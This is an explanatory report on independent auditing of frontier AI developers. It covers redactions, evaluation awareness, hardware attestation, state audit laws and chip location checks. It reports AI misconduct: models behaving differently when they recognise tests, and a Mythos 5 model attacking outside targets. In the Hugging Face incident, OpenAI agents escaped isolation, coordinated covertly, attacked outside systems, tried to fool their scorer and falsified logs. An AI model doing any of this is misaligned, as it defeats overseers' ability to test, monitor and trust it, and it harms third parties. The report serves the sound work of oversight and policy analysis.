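Auditors with access to a company may still not see everything that matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four outside groups but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

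The public may see much less of the evidence than an auditor does. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the monitoring review, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR had better terms at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

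Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That concern is reasonable. Disclosing the redactions warns readers that a conclusion rests on evidence they cannot see, but it does not help them judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A regulator or a second auditor with access to the unredacted report could judge that without revealing the details to rivals.

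### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, can distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks somebody is judging it, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation can do any harm.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and longer tasks by AI agents. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the user wanted a useful answer or was measuring the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers chose each model's questions from a list of 20, because questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another.

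They then calculated the AUROC, a standard measure of how well scores separate two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the same company's older ones.

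These figures measure what models can do when asked directly, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then act differently. Li and colleagues treat the figures as an upper limit on awareness, but this assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real transcripts came from public sources and probably do not match any company's traffic. Writing style also mattered. In a separate comparison, all six models rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

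Other research has found models raising the possibility without being asked. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute put eight recent models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and analyzed their written reasoning (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its behavior in these exercises may be a poor guide to what it would do on a real network.

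The results for Anthropic's models are hard to interpret for a different reason. Mythos 5 tried to attack somebody outside the exercise in 60 percent of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 did so in only 0.3 percent. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that the exercise was testing their alignment (whether they act as people intend), so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop was real.

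*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model often mentioned that it might be in a test.

Models may even answer differently depending on who is auditing them. In an experiment that Krywko describes, the nonprofit Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company, although the effects were small on average. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so auditors may not detect the problem by reading it.

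One response is to make tests more realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes tests that continue from where a real session ended, so the model sees a history of genuine work. To check how realistic a test is, a judge compares its transcript with a real one and picks the more realistic. A third of the real transcripts also contain misbehavior, so the judge can't identify the test by misbehavior alone.

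The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably do not yet give to models. A model with this information could reasonably classify such a task as a likely test, however realistic the details are.

Researchers can also look for patterns in a model's internal activity that occur when it identifies a situation as a likely test, then suppress them. In some experiments, this has made models behave more as they do in real use. Outsiders need white-box access to do this, and few have it. Chiodo would rather sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen.

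None of these methods lets an auditor promise that a model will behave after release. Bad behavior in a test deserves more weight than good behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model labels the situation a simulation, because some models do the same in real use. Auditors can also put more effort into testing whether the company's controls would stop the model from doing serious harm if it tried. These tests depend less on the model's motives, although a model that hides its abilities could still make the controls look stronger than they are.

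### Models that change during an audit

The review of OpenAI's monitoring covered the system as it stood on or before July 21. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review, so it had changed somewhat by the time the evaluators published their summary on October 22.

METR's study of Anthropic used about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR published it on November 5, which is quick for work of this kind. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a three-month-old finding about such performance would be about as outdated as a six-month-old finding was a year earlier.

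Auditors could work faster, but people need time to answer questions, a company has to check a draft for secrets, and some problems appear only after repeated tests. Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks on whatever changes fastest, which would help more with some claims than with others. A finding that a company tests every model before staff can use it may hold for many releases, but a finding about one model's knowledge of biology may no longer hold for the next version.

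Embedded evaluators help because they already know the company when a new model arrives. But they still have to test each model, and if a developer releases one every few weeks, testing the latest version could take up all their time.

### Whether the tested model is the model in use

Auditors usually test a copy of the model that the developer gives them. The developer could supply the wrong copy, by mistake or on purpose, or change the public version later. Comparing answers from the test copy and the public version, as an AAL-2 auditor would, exposes many differences but could miss a change that affects only rare requests.

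Hardware could provide stronger evidence by signing a record of what it ran. The process would work roughly like this:

1. Software calculates a fingerprint of the model's weights, filters and instructions. This is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number in the files.
2. When a server loads the model, a protected part of the hardware calculates the fingerprint for itself.
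3. The auditor sends its test questions with a random number. The hardware runs the test and signs a record of the fingerprint, the questions, the answers and the random number, using a secret key that the company cannot read.
4. The auditor checks the signature with a matching public key from the manufacturer. The random number shows that the company has not reused an old record.
5. Later, the servers that handle customers' requests produce signed records too, and the auditor checks that the fingerprints match.

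A matching fingerprint would show that two servers had loaded the same files. Comparing fingerprints would catch a developer that gave auditors a different model, but not a model that behaves better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, because its fingerprint stays the same.

The basic cryptography is well established, and some AI chips can already use a stored key to prove their identity. Extending this to everything a frontier developer runs is much harder, because a large model runs on many chips at once and the signed record would have to cover all of them and the software that connects them. Companies also convert a model into several formats to make it faster, each with its own fingerprint, and often change its filters. Auditors would need a list of approved fingerprints and a way to detect servers that produced no records. Brundage and colleagues reserve such hardware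 checks for AAL-4, which they did not expect to be ready before late 2027.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They then broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and, in unusual detail, how they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

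The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test's design contributed. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good. METR thinks a full investigation should trace the causes in training and judge the fixes, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

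OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, and they spent six days on its premises in total.

| Visit | Main evidence | Share of relevant agent activity covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80 transcripts at first, then 200 more and 1.2 million message-board entries | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study the entries | About 30% | A better account of the agents' reasoning, with a warning that important events could be missing |
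| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | A little over 90% | A chronology of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery that some had falsified records |

The transcripts included the models' full written reasoning. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check whether the last set of transcripts was complete, they chose 100 of the agents' messages to each other at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the message board. The share in the table is slightly lower because many transcripts had gaps.

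Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. About 95 percent were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

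Records and interviews were enough to support most of these detailed findings about a complicated event. The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request data and rely on OpenAI's statement that nobody had redacted the transcripts.

In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had also tampered with the evidence by making a command appear to produce a result that it had not produced. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments with this, but could not rule out subtler ones. Signing the finished log would not have solved the problem, because the agents changed the results before the log recorded them.

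Nobody could have read so much material in six days, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, analyze it. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They checked what they could by hand but had to trust much of its analysis.

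OpenAI published its own account on the same day. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see that account before publication, and checking it was outside their assignment.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has after a crash. The timeline partly supports this complaint. The investigators could not draw confident conclusions after the two days OpenAI had planned. They did not learn that agents had falsified records until their third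 visit, which was possible because OpenAI chose to invite them back.

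## Who may audit, who pays, and which laws call for audits

A company that hires an auditor can usually replace it, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Frontier developers also decide how much access auditors get, which gives them further influence over them. METR's policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free use of their models and computing credits. Even so, METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the pressure exists even without fees, changing who pays will remove only part of it.

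Supporters of AI audits often point to accounting firms, which have the same conflict of interest and depend on their reputations. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came out. Andersen is an awkward example because it had a great reputation to lose and approved the accounts anyway. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a partner who upset Enron would have put more than $50 million a year at risk.

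### What the record of financial auditing suggests

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The simplest of its several remedies requires firms that audit companies listed in the United States to register with a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Registration lets the regulator identify auditors and expel bad ones, but it doesn't make them more independent, just as licences didn't make Enron's auditors at Arthur Andersen independent.

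Oversight of auditors seems to matter more. Before 2002, the big accounting firms reviewed each other, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review only weeks after Enron went bankrupt. The board now sends its own inspectors. In 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board chooses riskier audits to inspect, so the average is probably better, but this is still a poor result after two decades of supervision. Some evidence suggests that inspections help. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious problems at their clients.

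Cooling-off periods apply when people move between an auditor and the company it audits. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. The rule makes it harder for an auditor to get a good job at the company by going easy on it, but it also narrows both sides' choice of staff.

Rotation rules limit how long an auditor can work for the same company. American law makes the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years, while the European Union generally makes listed companies change the whole firm after ten. In 2011 the US audit oversight board considered requiring companies to change firms, but it later dropped the idea. Opponents argued that new auditors are more likely to miss things because they know least about the company in their first years. This objection is stronger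 for AI developers, whose systems change within months. Rotation also conflicts with the case for embedded evaluators, who are useful largely because they already know the company.

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the audited company to choose and pay the auditor. For example, companies could pay into a pool that a public body uses to hire and assign auditors. There are few examples of this in financial auditing. In England, a central body appoints the auditors of most local councils and sets their fees. There was still a severe shortage of auditors, and only about 1 percent of the audits for 2022–23 were finished on time.

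Stronger evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool and faced random rechecks. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment pool. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than rechecking a judgment about a model's safety.

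For frontier AI, having a public body assign and inspect auditors looks more promising than only registering them. Requiring developers to change auditors periodically looks premature while so few organizations can do the audits.

### A small supply of auditors

METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio account for much of the outside work that developers have disclosed. METR sent six researchers to Anthropic. Sending teams of that size to ten developers would take 60 people, many with skills that the developers also want.

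People move easily between organizations in this field. By the time the Ziosi report for the Carnegie Endowment came out, one of its writers had gone to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. A strict cooling-off period would protect independence, but the field is so small that it could also exclude many of the people who know enough to conduct an audit.

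Accounting firms could supply staff and experience in checking controls, then hire specialists to test the models. But some have commercial ties to AI developers. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to its 470,000 employees. Such a firm would have to show that it could criticize a supplier or business partner.

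### Following a policy and having a good one

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety policy, or whether the policy is good enough. Most legislators have chosen the first kind of audit, which is easier to do and doesn't require the state to decide what counts as safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that people still disagree about the key risks and how they might arise. But a developer that promises very little can easily pass a compliance audit, and every extra promise is another one it could break, so these audits give developers little reason to promise much.

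| | Must the developer have outside checks? | Who chooses the outsider? | What does the outsider judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, annually from 2028 | Developer | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | Developer | Mainly compliance, though credentialed auditors may also assess risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Developer | The model; the AI Office can judge the policy |
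| White House Accord | Promised, but not enforceable | Developer | Unsettled |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Developer | Whatever the agreement covers, sometimes including the developer's risk analysis |
| California's November proposals | Yes, if legislators agree | Possibly the state | Compliance with standards set by the state |

### Illinois requires annual audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe its audit requirement as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws, which SB 315 otherwise resembles. The requirement applies to large frontier developers, using the same computing power and revenue thresholds as those laws.

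The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. They must also have a published framework from that date, although most will already have one because of California's law. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

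The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the audit also covers the developer's promises. The framework must address ten topics, including danger thresholds and the security of model weights, but the Act sets no minimum for them. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit mostly does not cover them.

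The auditor's work could go further because the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer publicly claims that its model cannot help build a weapon, the auditor may have to look at the test behind the claim to decide whether it is misleading. But the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor could approve such a statement even if it was wrong.

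The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a detailed body of rules, but frontier AI has no equivalent. Auditors must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that hires specialists could qualify.

Under the Act's independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that resells a developer's products may audit that developer. The Act does not require a cooling-off period, rotation of auditors or state approval of them. The audit report must disclose individual auditors' conflicts of interest, but the Act does not expressly disqualify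 auditors who have them.

Auditors get all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act doesn't expressly entitle them to test a model or interview staff. The developer may make them read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. A good auditor could probably still settle many claims that depend on records, such as whether a safety test finished before a release. It would have to negotiate for the access needed to check claims about a model's abilities.

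The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor saw, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must redact it and publish the redacted copy with a summary the developer writes. The auditor does not have to confirm that the summary is fair, though Brundage and colleagues would require this.

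State officials also receive the redacted version. If they ask for access to the report, the Act lets the developer make the same redactions. An official who wants to know whether the redacted material matters may therefore have to start an investigation.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can sue. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalties, so a critical audit could give the state grounds for a case. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

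A developer may instead follow a federal law or guidance document that Illinois recognizes as equivalent, but only if that law or document requires independent audits at least as strict as the Act's. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as part of a wider move toward verification. That description is fair for a developer's records and procedures, but much less so for the safety of its models.

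### Audit duties that California and New York dropped

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that neither the California nor the New York law has a similar audit duty. Both states had considered one.

California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the summer of 2025, its successor, SB 53, contained a weaker requirement, with annual audits starting only in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in September. New York's RAISE Act originally required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators removed this requirement before the June 2025 vote, months before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated her own changes. The Illinois clause closely resembles the one New York dropped.

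Audits under these clauses would mainly have tested whether developers complied with the law and their own safety protocols. Restoring the clauses would have given officials better evidence when developers broke their protocols, but developers could still have written weak ones.

### California regulates the auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

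CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces a California law that, from January 1, 2029, bars anyone from offering or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can design a pathogen would probably not count by itself.

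To register, auditors provide their contact details, any qualifications, and a description of their services and the standards they use. They do not have to take an exam. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the aim was to ensure the state could identify reliable auditors if a later law required audits. Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed the bill.

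AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not review their own work or take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. No one may negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it.

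Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law does not, so an auditor could take a job there right after finishing a report. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

The audit report must describe material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which would help readers judge how far to trust the report. But the auditor only has to give it to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

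The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for auditors who show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. The state will call these auditors independent verification organizations, or IVOs. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

This credential concerns skill in assessing risk, so it could support audits of whether a policy is good enough. But applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. An earlier version of the bill would have required a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law instead has the agency set criteria for the auditors and convene working groups to help identify standards.

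Developers might volunteer for an audit because it could help them in court. Suppose a hospital sues a developer after its model helps criminals break into the hospital's network. The amendments recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how this benefit shrank:

1. At first, certification of the model would have given the developer an affirmative defense, which could defeat the hospital's claim.
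2. A later version would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the hospital proved otherwise.
3. In the final law, an audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

A law firm's article on Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the developer if the auditor had warned about the weakness and the developer ignored it, because the hospital would want the court to see the report. The law therefore gives developers some reason to seek an audit if they expect a good result, but those with more to hide may avoid one.

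### The executive order and its expert group

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. The agency now has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. It must also open the auditor registry in 2027 instead of by January 2029, though the Mondaq article gives both May 1 and December 1 as the deadline. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

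The order also asked for expert advice on stronger measures, including whether IVOs should work on site at frontier developers. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) names the four advisers as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The report met its November 16 deadline, and Newsom presented it two days later.

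The report recommends that California set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Auditors would judge developers against a public minimum standard, which Illinois lacks. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would need licences, which the state could revoke. They would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

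The panel also wants California to consider assigning auditors to developers itself. The Gujarat experiment supports this remedy more than any other, although developers could still pressure auditors if they controlled the auditors' access. The panel recommends a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, so the surcharge would make audits more expensive without paying for more auditors.

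None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Virginia is at an earlier stage, with its legislature having ordered a study of licensing for AI auditors that could lead to a bill in early 2027.

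### Outside evaluation in Europe

The EU Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation of models, not audits of companies. A signatory may skip the evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if a sufficient search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluator. Signatories must explain their choice of evaluators to the AI Office or justify using none.

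After release, signatories should also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Free access removes one cost for independent researchers, but the company still has considerable influence over who receives it.

These evaluators mainly judge the model. The AI Office can decide whether the company's safety framework is adequate, and it doesn't depend on the company for fees or future contracts.

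### Voluntary promises

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord also accepts an evaluator in place of an auditor, so a company might have one model tested and leave its policies unexamined. No court could enforce the accord, and Illinois probably could not accept it as equivalent to the audit its own law requires.

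About two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed his company to accepting them, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The agreements that followed give outsiders much better access than Illinois law guarantees. METR has also used its access to Anthropic to judge whether the company's reasoning about risk is sound, which goes beyond checking whether staff followed a policy. But the developers chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms, and no law requires them to renew the agreements.

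### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a general audit requirement for frontier developers. The VET AI Act, from Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidelines for internal and external checks on AI systems. The bill would help supply the missing standards, but developers could still decline an audit. The guidelines would determine whether the checks go beyond a company's own policy.

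The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is much stricter. Developers could not release an advanced model without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The program would test how dangerous the model is, regardless of what the developer's policy promised. Because the government would run the program, developers could not choose a more lenient tester. But the department would have to compete with developers for the few people who know how to test such models.

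## How response times show where a chip is

Measuring how quickly an exported chip responds to a message can help check whether it has gone to China, a much narrower task than auditing a frontier developer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message from a computer in Malaysia within a few milliseconds cannot be in China.

In a response-time location check, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, exchanges timed messages with the chip. Brass and Aarne describe the idea for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Most of the methods they describe come from cloud storage, where customers wanted to know whether a provider had quietly moved their data abroad to save money.

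### One check, step by step

Suppose a company has installed covered chips in Johor, at the southern end of the Malay Peninsula, and there is a landmark server in a data center nearby. A check on one chip would go roughly like this:

1. The server that holds the chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark server. Firewalls usually block such traffic, so the owner has to allow it first.
2. The landmark server generates a random number, known as a challenge, notes the time and sends it.
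3. The chip signs the challenge with its own secret key and returns the signature.
4. The landmark server notes when the answer arrives and confirms that the signature is genuine.
5. It converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The challenge has to be a fresh random number. If the owner knew it in advance, a chip in China could sign it the day before, and an accomplice's computer next to the landmark server could return the signature immediately. Since nobody can predict the number, the challenge has to travel to the chip and the signature has to travel back.

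The landmark server takes both times from its own clock. The chip's clock therefore doesn't need to be accurate, and the owner gains nothing by tampering with it.

Most AI chips can't run this exchange alone. An implementation brief with no named author, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains that an ordinary processor in the same server would handle the connection and pass messages to and from the AI chip. This is safe as long as the AI chip signs every timed challenge. If an owner kept the ordinary processor in Johor and moved the AI chip to China, the extra distance between them would lengthen the delay. But if the AI chip signed only once, to open the connection, and the ordinary processor answered every later challenge, the timing would show only where the ordinary processor is.

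### Why the chip has to prove its identity

In chip attestation, a chip proves its identity by creating a signature with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. The landmark server checks the signature with the matching public key from the manufacturer.

Without attestation, the landmark server would measure the distance to whatever computer answered. A smuggler could send the chip to China and leave a cheap laptop in Johor to reply in its place, and the replies would still arrive on time.

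If the chip calculates its own location, the landmark server must also authenticate itself. Scott Best of the chip security company Rambus says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the owner of a private data center could set up machines that imitate Google's servers. The chip would then wrongly calculate that it was a few milliseconds from a real one.

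Nvidia's recent chips can already prove their identity. This feature serves customers who process sensitive data on somebody else's servers and want proof that they are using a genuine chip in a protected mode. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks this proof for Nvidia's H100 and newer B200. James Petrie, a computing security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the processors already contain the key needed for location checks.

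The key has to stay secret even from the chip's owner. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that an owner who could read the key could load it onto a second chip elsewhere and have that chip answer in place of the first.

A signature identifies the chip, but somebody also has to know where it should be. IAPS suggests a central registry that records each chip's serial number, buyer and approved location. Without a registry, a check could still show that a responding chip is outside China, but nobody would have the complete list of chips needed to identify those that failed to respond.

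### From time to distance

The landmark server calculates the limit as follows:

**distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2**

The round-trip time is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer. Processing time is the part the chip spends signing. The calculation divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds at most 100 km to the chip's possible distance. Radio and laser signals sent through air or space can travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, which raises that limit to 150 km. An owner might beat the fiber limit with special equipment, but not the 150 km limit, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

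The landmark server should subtract only the processing time that the chip is certain to need. If it subtracts one millisecond and the chip takes only half a millisecond to sign, the fiber limit will be 50 km too short, and a chip that is too far away might pass. Subtracting nothing is the cautious choice, though it makes the limit slightly too long.

Suppose the chip in Johor responds in 4 milliseconds and the landmark server subtracts nothing from that time. The chip is then within 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km of the server if the signal traveled by fiber, and within 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km however it traveled. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 1,900 km away, so a response from there would take at least 19 milliseconds by fiber and nearly 13 at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip is therefore not in Hainan, and small timing errors would not change that conclusion.

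The check is much better at ruling out distant locations than at showing where the chip is. The area within 400 km of Johor includes Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra. An official would know that the chip had not reached China, but not whether it was in the building named on the export licence.

Sites close to a restricted country allow far less time for a response. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk, Poland, which is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A landmark server in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the chip's answer arrived in less than 1 millisecond, or about 0.7 milliseconds at the physical limit. Signing the answer could take up much of that time.

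### Why a slow answer proves nothing

If the chip took 40 milliseconds to answer, the fiber limit would be 4,000 km. A circle with that radius around Johor includes Hong Kong and Shanghai, so the chip might be in China. It might also be where it should be, with its answer slowed by a busy network or delayed on purpose by its owner.

Long delays are common because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that might pass through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km when the direct distance is about 7,500 km. In its figures, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is around nine times as far from Seoul. Under the formula, a 356-millisecond response shows only that the chip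 is within 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the response doesn't rule out any location.

Landmark servers send a series of challenges, typically 20 in one method, and use the shortest delay among the answers with valid signatures, because congestion and detours can only add time. If four challenges are answered in 11, 6, 4 and 9 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km by fiber, because a signal could not travel farther and back in 4 milliseconds.

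If a chip never responds quickly, its response times may not rule out a restricted country. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that officials then treat the chip as if it might be there. Under this rule, owners would gain nothing by delaying responses, but honest owners with poor connections would also come under suspicion.

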